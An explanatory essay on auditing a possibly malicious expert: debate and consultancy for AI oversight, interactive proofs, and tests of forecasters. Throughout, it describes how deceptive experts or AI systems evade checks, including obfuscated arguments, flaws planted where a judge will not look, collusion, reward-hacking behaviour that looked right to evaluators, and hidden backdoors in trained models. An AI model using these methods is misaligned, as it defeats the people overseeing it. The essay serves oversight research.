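# Can a non-expert check the work of a malicious expert?

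## Checking one expert and choosing between two are different tasks

People regularly act on expert work that they could not have produced and cannot fully evaluate, such as a diagnosis, an engineer's report or a tax opinion. They usually trust the expert, with good reason. The harder case is an expert who may want them to believe something false. In *Experts*, a paper on the philosophy of knowledge, Goldman (2001) traces this problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Economists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have since studied their own versions of it.

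Suppose a consumer consults a financial adviser who does not care what happens to her savings. He recommends a fund that earns him a commission if she buys it, and gives her forty pages of reasoning, with projected returns, a comparison with other products and a section on tax. She can follow some of it, and she has one evening to decide.

The consumer is the judge, a non-expert (a person or a weaker AI model) who must accept or reject an expert's claim. The adviser is a malicious expert if he knows more than the judge and chooses what to say to get her to accept a false claim. Auditing means deciding whether one expert's work is sound without a rival expert to compare it with. When auditing, the judge can err by accepting unsound work (a false acceptance) or rejecting sound work (a false rejection).

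Now suppose a second adviser tells her not to buy the fund. Deciding which adviser is right is called adjudication. It is a different task from auditing the first adviser with more help, because it produces a comparison rather than a verdict on one piece of work.

### The problem as Christiano and Goldman stated it

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, used almost the same case in an undated Arbital essay, *Human arguments and AI control*. In his examples, finance professionals are supposedly helping a consumer choose products, or physicists are supposedly helping an undergraduate predict the result of a new experiment. The experts don't care about the user or about what is true. The user has little time and lacks the necessary background, but she wants decisions nearly as good as the experts would make if they cared. She can influence the experts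 only through their incentives. Christiano assumes that she controls those more or less completely, as the designers of an AI system control its training. A real consumer has less control, since she does not set her adviser's commission.

Christiano's experts are indifferent, not hostile, but the difference is small, because an expert who is paid for persuading will defend a false claim whenever it persuades better than the true one. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at the AI company OpenAI in late 2019, gives the example of a physicist whose employer pays him according to how good his answers look to a layperson. The physicist has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers.

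The Arbital essay is about experts whom the user cannot check, and its simplest arrangement already involves two of them. The user gets a recommendation from one expert, asks a second to argue against it, and rewards whichever is more persuasive. Christiano offered this as an illustration and said that he knew of no literature on the question.

Goldman has names for both situations. In the novice/expert problem, a layperson must decide whether to trust a claimed expert, and Goldman cites the philosopher John Hardwig, for whom such trust is necessarily blind. In the novice/2-expert problem, the layperson hears two claimed experts who disagree and asks which one is more credible. Goldman treats the two-expert problem as a more specific form of the novice/expert problem and gives most of his attention to it. (The contrast he develops at length is with a different situation, in which experts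 appraise other experts and can start from their own opinions about the subject. A novice has no such opinions, or none that he trusts enough to use.)

Some of the five sources of evidence that Goldman lists require a rival expert. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes, and he never answers hers, a listener who understands little of the content can still take this as a sign of who knows more. The listener can't make this comparison with a lone adviser. Goldman's definition of expertise also suggests why being better than a rival is not enough to make someone an expert. He argues that someone slightly less mistaken than a badly mistaken community is still not an expert, because an expert must also hold a substantial body of true beliefs. Similarly, the better of two arguments can be unsound.

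Researchers have developed procedures to test these situations. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers before a judge. In consultancy, one expert argues to a judge for an assigned answer, which is usually wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend. A critic examines someone else's answer and says whether and where it is wrong, without having to oppose it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use such a critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model writes a solution, another agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. They call this "proposer-critic debate", but their judge is auditing with assistance, because she can reject the solution without endorsing a better one.

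### What adjudication takes for granted

Adjudication leads to the truth only under certain conditions, and the judge is rarely in a position to confirm them.

Choosing between two experts works only if one of them is right. Experimenters can arrange this because they choose the questions. Barnes and colleagues had one debater defend the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one, and they told the judge that exactly one of the two was trying to be helpful and make true claims. Nobody can tell the consumer that about her advisers. Even experiments that let disagreements arise naturally may exclude some cases where both experts are wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a weaker judge consults two stronger models, but only on questions where those models disagree at the start. The judge therefore never sees a question on which both initially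 gave the same wrong answer.

The experts also have to be about equally able. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way of training AI systems, points out that a debater who is too strong may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Its remedy is to have a model debate a copy of itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still assumes equal ability. It describes debate as an argument between two "equally-capable" systems, after which the judge tries to work out which is defending the correct answer.

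Irving and colleagues require that one debater's gain be the other's loss, because debaters who could both win might collude by agreeing on statements that sound consistent and are false. But experts can fail the judge without colluding. Two advisers who both earn their living from commissions on funds, for example, are biased in the same direction even if they have never met. *A model of expertise* (2001), a paper in economic theory, analyses a decision maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, she never gains from consulting both. If they are biased in opposite directions, she always gains, and an extended debate with rebuttals can bring out everything they know.

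Finally, truth has to be easier to defend than falsehood. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim ("it is harder to lie than to refute a lie") and say that only evidence can settle whether it holds in a particular setting. But later work on the same programme, reported in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. A long argument of this kind is called an obfuscated argument when neither the judge nor an honest expert can find the flaw. The honest side may be certain that something is wrong and still lose, because the rules Barnes and colleagues were using counted an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

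The judge's ability matters too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) conjectures that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the biases of those below it, though it describes the threshold as an intuition.

A defender of debate can fairly object that the 2018 proposal did not force anyone to take the wrong side. Both debaters may give the same answer, or one may admit ignorance, which the judge should reward if she shows it is justified. With perfect play, a debater who opened with a wrong answer would lose to an opponent who gave the right one. This objection seems correct, but it assumes that at least one debater knows the answer, or knows that neither of them does.

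### When neither expert is right

Suppose a judge picks the right side 80% of the time when one side is right, and suppose that in 40% of cases neither side is. Out of 100 contests, 60 have a right side, and she finds it in 48 of them. Her chosen answer is right with probability

0.80 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.48.

An experiment that used only questions on which exactly one adviser was right would measure her accuracy as 80%. In use, her accuracy is 48%. She cannot tell from the contests which 48 she got right, because all hundred produced a winner, and a wrong adviser who beat another wrong adviser looks like any other winner.

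Better judging could prevent at most 12 of her 52 wrong choices, the ones where one side was right and she picked the other. The remaining 40 come from contests where neither side was right. Even if she always picked the right side when there was one, she would be right only 60% of the time.

An audit of the winners could do more. If a check passed 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it would pass about 43 of the 48 right answers and about 10 of the 52 wrong ones, so about 81% of the answers she accepted would be right. However, she would reject nearly half of the winners and have no answer in those cases.

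The 40% is an assumption, and how realistic it is depends on how hard the questions are and how much the experts' mistakes overlap. Elasky and colleagues report that two strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, solved 62.5% and 60.5% of abstract reasoning puzzles working alone. If the two failed independently, both would be wrong on about 15% of the puzzles. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, both would be wrong on about 38%. The 80% judge would then be right on between 50% and 68% of the puzzles, depending on the overlap.

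Two expert models probably share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found substantially more agreement among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Having a model debate its own copy makes the two experts equally able, but it also gives them the same blind spots.

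*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports more mixed results. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so several models agreeing on the same mistake was a more common problem than all of them being wrong. When experts share a mistake, a judge who relies on disagreement between them to spot errors gets no warning.

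### Honest mistakes and planted flaws

An audit is more likely to catch an honest expert's mistakes than a malicious expert's deliberate flaws. Honest mistakes can fall anywhere, including in the parts the judge happens to check, whereas a malicious expert puts the flaw where the judge will not look.

Goldman distinguishes between exoteric statements, which a novice may be able to verify, and esoteric ones, which belong to the expert's field and which she cannot assess from her own knowledge. For example, the consumer can confirm the fund's published fee but cannot assess the model behind the projected returns. If the adviser is honest, she can reasonably check the fee and extend some trust to the rest, because care in one place is evidence of care in another. But a malicious adviser will get the fee right to gain that trust.

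*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which an organiser checks a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. She can compare each of the schedule's J requirements for speakers and rooms with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict and she checks one requirement at random, she has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict, whatever the model does.

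Suppose J is 200 and she has time for 40 checks. If a careless but honest scheduler has broken ten requirements in random places, she will find at least one of them about 90% of the time, whichever 40 she picks. If a malicious scheduler has broken just one, a spot check (checking only a random sample of the steps) finds it 20% of the time. If she always begins with the first day and he knows it, he puts the conflict on the last day and she never finds it. Her task is also easier than the consumer's, because she recognises a conflict when she sees one, while the consumer could read the false step in the forty pages and not know it was false.

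Financial auditors meet the same difficulty, even though they are experts and have access to a company's records. The UK's Financial Reporting Council distinguishes fraud from error by intent in its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 240* (2025). It warns that procedures that work for detecting error may not work for fraud, because people who commit fraud may forge documents, leave transactions out of the records or lie to the auditor. Collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. Auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees, because managers can often override the controls meant to prevent it.

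Even when nobody intends it, flaws can also be concentrated where the judge cannot see them. Barnes and colleagues mention an AI agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip shown to the human evaluator. Because training rewarded whatever passed her inspection, the errors that survived were the ones she could not see, which makes them much more like planted flaws than accidental ones for the person checking.

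### Why people who oversee AI face this problem

Li (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observes that AI systems now match and sometimes surpass human experts on a range of demanding tasks, which makes accurate oversight urgent. Much of that oversight is auditing. Zhang and colleagues note that once a model is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in consultancy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. A supervisor who checked such a task by redoing it would lose most of the benefit of delegating it.

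When developers train a model on judges' verdicts, the judges' errors also affect what the model learns. Elasky and colleagues point out that false acceptances are then more harmful than false rejections, because a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward for good work.

Christiano proposed using human experts in place of AI systems in experiments on these questions, but he saw limits to the comparison. People may follow the norms of polite argument even when breaking those norms would benefit them, and they may not be very good at deception. An AI system's way of thinking is also likely to be far less familiar to its user than a financial adviser's is to a client.

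## What proof theory allows: a weak checker facing one strong prover

Computer scientists study a mathematical version of the auditing problem. They call the expert the prover and the judge the verifier. The prover can compute far more than the verifier and will say anything to convince her. The verifier has little computing time, but she can choose her questions at random so he cannot prepare for them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, introduced these procedures, called interactive proofs, in 1985.

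An interactive proof comes with two guarantees, which Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define as follows. Completeness means that if the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules always convinces the verifier. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince her with a probability above some stated δ, whatever he does:

- true claim, honest prover: Pr[accept] = 1
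- false claim, any prover: Pr[accept] ≤ δ

Soundness limits false acceptances, whatever the prover's motives. Completeness rules out false rejections only if the prover cooperates. A malicious expert can deliberately fail to prove something true, so a rejection shows the verifier only that this prover did not prove the claim. She can make δ, the chance of accepting a false claim, as small as she likes by repeating the procedure. If a false claim passes one run half the time, it passes ten independent runs about once in a thousand.

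### Catching a false sum

The sum-check protocol shows how a verifier can catch a false claim about a calculation she has not done herself. Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of g(x, y) = 2x + xy over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 3, so the sum is 5. The verifier could easily add these four values herself. With 30 variables there would be more than a billion values, too many for her to add, but the procedure would be the same.

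All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that both parties keep only the remainder after dividing by 97. Because 97 is prime, two different formulas of the form aX + b have the same value for at most one of the 97 possible values of X. The protocol depends on this fact. An honest run goes like this:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 5. He also sends the sum with x left open, s₁(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 2X + 3X = 5X.
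2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 + 5 = 5, which matches the claim. She then draws a random number from 0 to 96 and gets 10. Since s₁(10) = 50, the prover now has to show that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 50.
3. The prover sends s₂(Y) = g(10,Y) = 20 + 10Y.
4. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 20 + 30 = 50. She draws a second random number, 7, and computes s₂(7) = 90.
5. She works out g(10,7) = 20 + 70 = 90 for herself. The two numbers match and she accepts.

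Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. He can't send 5X, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. He has to send a false formula, such as 6X, which passes the check in step 2. 6X and 5X agree only at X = 0. If the verifier draws 0, the prover can answer truthfully from then on without being caught, but the chance of this is only 1 in 97.

If she draws 10, he is committed to 60, but the true value is 50. He needs another false formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 60, such as 20 + 20Y, which agrees with the true 20 + 10Y only at Y = 0. If she then draws 7, his formula gives 160, which is 63 modulo 97. Her own calculation of g(10,7) gives 90, so she rejects. He has two chances to escape detection, each at most 1 in 97, so his overall probability of escaping is at most 2/97, or about 2.1%, however he picks his formulas.

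The draws have to be unpredictable. A prover who knew the first draw would be 10 could send 56X + 72. Modulo 97, its values at 0 and 1 are 72 and 31, which add to 6. Its value at 10 is 50, which is the true value, so he could tell the truth for the rest of the run and win. The dishonest scheduler had the same advantage when he knew the organiser always started with the first day.

For a formula with n variables, each with exponent at most d, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, a lying prover escapes detection with probability at most nd/p. With 30 variables of exponent one and a prime near 2⁶¹, this bound is roughly 1 in 10¹⁷. The verifier exchanges 30 rounds of messages and evaluates the formula once, instead of a billion times. If she spot-checked the billion cases instead, she would almost certainly miss a single misreported case. Sum-check does better because a lie about one case changes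 the prover's formula at nearly every point she might draw.

### How far a single prover can go

Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a verifier questioning one all-powerful prover can check exactly those claims that a computer could settle using a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. Moderate here means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues list perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns among the problems in this class. A prover who had worked out the whole game could therefore convince a beginner that a position is lost for Black. The beginner would need only arithmetic and random numbers, with no knowledge of strategy and no second prover to argue against the first.

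Shamir's prover may need more computing power than any real machine has, even when he is honest. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum therefore developed doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The verifier needs far less time, often little more than she needs to read the input. Soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

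In this construction, the verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the depth of the computation, which is the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. It depends much less on the total number of steps. A long computation therefore takes little work to check if it is long because it does many things side by side, but a lot if each step has to wait for the one before.

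A verifier can save more work if she assumes that the prover can't break standard cryptography. The guarantee then covers only provers with realistic computing power. Computer scientists call this weaker guarantee computational soundness, and they call procedures that provide it arguments rather than proofs. Chen and colleagues note that people already use arguments widely, and cite a system for anonymous digital payments.

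### Why human judgement breaks these proofs

All of these results require a precise mathematical definition of the computation. In the last step of sum-check, the verifier put x = 10 and y = 7 into the formula for g. If g(x, y) had instead been a lawyer's opinion of clause (x, y) of a contract, the verifier could not have done this, because the lawyer can only give an opinion on the four clauses that exist, and (10, 7) is not one of them.

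The lawyer is an oracle, meaning that the verifier can ask questions but can't inspect how the answers are reached. Much of what people want from AI systems depends on oracles of this kind. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the example of training a language model to draft laws and contracts. Only a person can judge whether a passage is right, and single characters matter, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But having an expert read a whole contract carefully for each training label would be far too expensive.

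A result relativizes if it still holds when the computation can consult any oracle, or black box. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Neither does the related PCP theorem, which says that a prover can rewrite a solution to any problem in a large class so that a reader has a real chance of catching a false one by looking at three randomly chosen bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false when the computation has access to a black box. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute, argued that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

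### What a second prover adds, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues describe debate as the response to this problem, because adding a second prover makes checking possible again when there is an oracle. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge asks her how many of the seven are in 0–7 and how many are in 8–15, and she says four and three. The four is correct but the three should be two, so her opponent Bob points to 8–15. Alice says that one of the three is in 8–11 and two are in 12–15, and Bob points to 12–15. She says that one is in 12–13 and one is in 14–15, and he points to 14–15. Asked which of those two numbers is prime, she picks 15. The judge checks only this number and finds that 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

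Without Bob, the judge would guess which half to look at each time, and would arrive at the false entry 1 time in 16. For a list of a billion numbers, her chance would be one in a billion, whereas Bob would still lead her there in 30 steps. Primes have a mathematical definition, so she could do without him by using an interactive proof. But if the entries were clauses, and the question were whether a lawyer would accept each one, she couldn't use the interactive proof. Bob's method would still work, because the judge only has to ask the lawyer about a clause that exists.

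Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to a debate between two provers who play perfectly. If she only reads one prover's answer and supporting evidence, without questioning him, she can settle only questions in NP, whose answers come with evidence she can check directly. The result, DEBATE = PSPACE, looks like Shamir's IP = PSPACE, but unlike Shamir's it relativizes, meaning that it still holds if the judge and provers can all consult the same oracle.

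The 2018 theorem allowed both provers unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have had to search through every possible solution to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this weakness. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, including every answer from the oracle. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, asking the oracle if necessary. If the computation takes T steps, the honest prover's work is of order T log T, and the number of questions to the oracle does not grow with T. This holds even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power.

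Bob acts as a critic here. Alice's transcript either contains an error or it doesn't, so the two experts can't both be wrong. But if Bob misses an error or chooses not to report it, the verifier will accept Alice's false claim. Chen and colleagues want to avoid relying on a second prover's ability and honesty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two further assumptions. The provers can accurately predict human judgements without asking anyone, and a person who read all of the reasoning with great care could judge it. Obfuscated arguments do not meet the second assumption.

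People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for an oracle whose answers vary at random. It works only if small errors in the probabilities of the answers change the result only a little. In their example, a survey of yes-or-no answers, a few errors hardly change the average, but a single error changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. They measure this sensitivity as K, and the verifier needs a number of human answers proportional to K², regardless of the length of the computation.

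That number does not grow, but it is large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. A proof of this kind does not need tight constants, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer. The theorem shows how the required work grows with the length of the task, but gives little indication of whether that much work is feasible.

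### Where one prover is enough after all

No efficient single-prover procedure can work for every computation that uses an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this in 2025, and Chen and colleagues explain the idea behind it. Suppose a computation takes an oracle's random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. A prover who misreports one answer reverses the result, and the other 9,999 answers contain no clue about the false one. To have a 50% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to ask the oracle 5,000 of the questions herself.

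This impossibility holds only when a single false answer can overturn the result and the answers have no pattern. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if either condition is absent.

They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong, and they call an argument with this property robust. They think robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that depends on every human answer being right does not mean very much.

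Their simplest protocol for robust computations uses cryptography and has three stages:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. He sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. Later he can reveal any entry and show that it was on the list, but he can't change an entry without breaking the cryptography.
2. He proves that he has a list that matches the fingerprint, and that the computation gives the claimed result if the answers on this list are correct. The verifier doesn't have to read the list. At this stage he could still have made the answers up.
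3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and she puts the same questions to the oracle.

If at most a fraction ε of the answers are false, the result is still correct because the computation is robust. If more are false, the checker misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%, and she can reduce this by checking more entries. The fingerprint prevents the prover from waiting to see which entries she will check before deciding where to lie.

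Chen and colleagues also give two protocols for robust computations that need no cryptographic assumption. Both use interactive proofs of proximity, in which a verifier reads only a few positions of a long input and rejects if the input is far from every acceptable one. But the prover holds the list of questions to the oracle and their answers, and could misreport the positions the verifier asks for. The verifier can check with the oracle that an answer belongs to its question, but she also needs to know that the computation would have asked that question. If all the questions are fixed in advance, the prover can prove that it would have with an ordinary doubly-efficient proof.

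If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover has to work back through them layer by layer. At the start he sends a checksum of each layer, a short summary that at most one list close to the correct one can match. Without these checksums, he could switch between slightly different lists during the questioning.

The table shows the resources the protocols need, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. D is the depth of the computation, d is the number of layers of questions, and n is the length of the input. In the two protocols that don't use cryptography, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 2^(−σ).

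| Kind of computation | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | any prover | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, later questions depend on earlier answers | any prover | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, with cryptography | provers with realistic computing power | 1/ε | constant |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | provers with realistic computing power | 1 | log n |

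None of these numbers depends directly on how many questions the full computation involves. In the two protocols without cryptography, however, the verifier's computing time grows with the number of questions. This is not a serious obstacle if a computer does the verifier's work and a person supplies only the few judgements it requires.

The last row covers oracles with a strong mathematical structure and needs no robustness. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial (a formula with small exponents). The prover commits to two polynomials, G, which encodes his questions, and F, which encodes the answers. He proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and asks the oracle O one question to check that F(u) = O(G(u)). As in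 sum-check, two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a prover who falsified even one answer will almost certainly fail the check.

The difficulty with the lawyer arises again here, because the oracle has to answer at points that correspond to no real question. Chen and colleagues point out that a standard method can convert any database into a suitable polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database. The verifier therefore needs someone she trusts to process the whole database and answer her queries about the polynomial. That may be feasible for a company's accounts but is hard to imagine for a human adviser's judgement. Chen and colleagues present this protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn to imitate.

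### How many checks are enough

The usefulness of a spot check depends almost entirely on how much a liar has to falsify. If he must corrupt 5% of the answers to change the result, then 60 random checks all miss with probability

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or about 4.6%. For a 1% chance of missing, she needs 90 checks. She needs no more for ten million answers than for ten thousand.

If one bad step in 10,000 is enough to change the result, a checker who examines 60 steps at random has a 60/10,000, or 0.6%, chance of finding it. To find it 95% of the time, she would have to check 9,500 steps, so sampling would save her little work.

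Many expert arguments are more like the second case. The financial adviser's forty pages may contain hundreds of correct statements and one false assumption about growth, on which every projected return depends. Under Chen and colleagues' definition of robustness, a false answer that changes which questions come next counts as one error, and the result has to survive everything that follows from it. An argument in which each step depends on the one before will usually fail this test.

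A majority vote can pass it only when the vote isn't close. If 600 of 1,000 reviewers approve of the fund, a liar has to misreport at least 100 of their votes to remove the majority. If 510 approve, he has to misreport only 10.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust. For example, the verifier could rephrase a question, or put it to several people and take the majority answer. They leave open how to make this precise. Simple repetition does not seem to be enough. In an argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, a liar has to falsify only one, and a verifier who checks 60 steps finds it 60% of the time.

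Now suppose that 100 people judge each step and the majority decides, which gives 10,000 answers in total. If all the judges of a step agree, the liar can reverse the majority's verdict by misreporting 51 of their answers. That is about half of one percent of the total, and checking 60 answers at random finds at least one of the 51 only about 26% of the time. Asking more people protects against random mistakes, but a liar can concentrate his false answers on the step where they matter. To make his task harder, the argument would need several independent routes to the same conclusion, so that reversing any single step would not overturn it.

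Nobody yet knows how many real tasks have this property. Chen and colleagues' first priority for future work is to test which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether anyone can run their protocols efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask what happens if the oracle answers some questions wrongly. In all of these protocols, the oracle's answers define what is true, so if the consumer's reviewers find the false assumption about growth reasonable, she can check every one of their answers and still buy the fund.

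### What lies outside the proof

The verifier in these protocols is too weak to carry out the computation, but she has a description of it. She knows which questions to ask the oracle and how the result follows from the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where she has no such description, which would include tasks that people don't know how to do. The consumer has no such description either. She could check that the adviser had followed a given method, but she doesn't know which method leads to good advice.

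An interactive proof also verifies a particular answer, not the system that produced it. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone hired to train a model can hide misbehaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find. Later work has shown that in some settings the model's owner can remove such misbehaviour without finding it first. Even a model with a hidden flaw has only a small chance of getting a false claim through a sound interactive proof, but the owner would have to demand a proof of every answer she relied on. Some researchers train models to prove their answers this way, for tasks where interactive proofs already exist.

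Even a perfect proof covers only the claim as formally stated. The adviser might prove that a given formula, applied to the fund's past returns, predicts growth of 7% a year. His client could then be almost certain that he had done the calculation correctly, but she would not know whether past returns are a good guide to this fund's future, or whether she should be buying a fund at all. A malicious adviser who expects her to check the calculation can do it correctly but prove a figure for growth before fees. Users of proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs line by line, face the same problem, because the statement they prove may not be the one they meant.

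## What economic theory says about testing a single forecaster

The consumer who can't tell whether past returns are a good guide to the fund's future can still write down the adviser's forecasts and compare them with what happens. Economists have studied how much she can learn this way. In their models, a tester who knows nothing about the subject hears a forecaster's probabilities, sees what happens, and passes or fails him. She wants a test that will pass a true expert, who knows the real probabilities, and fail a pretender, who knows only how she will test him.

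### Looking calibrated without knowing anything

One forecast proves little. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance may have been right even if the day was dry. Over many days, the tester can check whether he is calibrated, meaning that it rained on about 70% of the days for which he said 70%, about 20% of the days for which he said 20%, and so on. The calibration score adds up his errors over all the forecasts p that he used:

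C = Σ (share of days with forecast p) × (frequency of rain on those days − p)²

A forecaster can get a perfect calibration score of zero without being informative. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an example in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% scores zero, and so does one who says 50% every day.

The second forecaster needed to know that it rains half the time, but a pretender can pass some tests without knowing even that. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a simple test that compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. The pretender keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. When the total is zero he says 50%, when it is negative he says 100%, and when it is positive he says 0%. The total never moves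 more than 0.5 from zero, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true share, whatever the weather.

A calibration test would catch this trick, because it checks the days when he said 100% separately. It would also catch any other fixed rule in the worst case. If the weather were dry whenever his rule gave 50% or more and wet whenever it gave less, all his forecasts would be badly wrong. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather, and shows that the forecaster can pass the test by randomising. Even an opponent who knows his method can't predict each day's random draw, so in the long run his calibration score is almost certain to be close to zero.

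Foster and Vohra's survey of this research, *Calibration* (2011), reports that a pretender can also pass finer checks, such as calibration on even-numbered days alone or on days after rain. If the tester waits long enough, the pretender can simultaneously pass every such check that a computer program could carry out.

### Why the pretender can always pass

Other tests besides calibration have this problem too. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) considers any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who states the true probabilities has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then a pretender can also have at least a 1 − ε chance of passing, whatever happens.

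A one-day test shows why. Tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. The forecaster gives each a probability, and the tester fails him if the weather is the kind he called least likely. If several kinds tie for least likely, she counts the one that comes first in the alphabet. The least likely of four kinds can't have a probability above 25%, so a true expert passes at least 75% of the time. The argument that a pretender can do as well goes like this:

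1. Treat the test as a game. The pretender chooses which kind of weather to call least likely, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weather. The pretender loses only if the two choices match.
2. Suppose the opponent chooses at random, with probabilities the pretender knows. The pretender can announce those probabilities and pass at least 75% of the time, because the test guarantees this to anyone who states the true probabilities.
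3. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If a player can secure some chance of winning whenever he knows the opponent's probabilities, then he has a random strategy that secures the same chance without knowing them.
4. In this game, the strategy is to pick one of the four kinds at random and call it least likely. Whatever the weather turns out to be, he fails only one time in four.

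Only step 4 depends on the details of this test. The other steps also work for tests that last many days, although the general proof needs a version of the theorem that covers infinite games.

A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the tester failed forecasters whenever one of the two kinds they rated least likely occurred. The pretender would have only a 50% chance of passing, but so would a true expert on a day when all four kinds were equally likely.

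The test still has some use. If snow is impossible, the true expert says so and never fails, while the pretender still fails a quarter of the time. But the gap between their failure rates can never exceed ε. A tester who wants true experts to fail at most 1% of the time can expect at most one extra failure per hundred pretenders. She can't fix this by repeating the test, because the same theorem applies to the longer test that results.

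Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to a tester who can watch forever and fail the forecaster at any point. They considered tests whose verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts he actually made, which they called future-independent, and showed that a pretender can pass any of them with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes. Shmaya proved in 2008 that essentially every test of one forecaster's day-by-day predictions has this weakness.

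Penalties don't screen out pretenders either. Suppose a forecaster who fails the test must pay £100,000, and a true expert has at most a 1% chance of failing. The expert will accept any fee above £1,000. But a pretender can keep his chance of failing barely above 1% whatever the data turn out to be, so almost any fee that attracts the expert will attract him too.

The pretender has to know the test, or at least the probabilities with which the tester will choose among several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy protects him against all future-independent tests. A secret test can therefore work, but only if he can't guess what it is likely to be.

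### Comparing two forecasters

A tester can do much better if a true expert is competing with the pretender. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a test that identifies which of two forecasters is informed, to any desired precision, in a fixed number of days. The test compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the events that occurred.

Suppose one forecaster says 80% every day for ten days, the other says 50%, and it rains on eight of the days. The probabilities they gave to this sequence are:

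- first forecaster: 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067
- second forecaster: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

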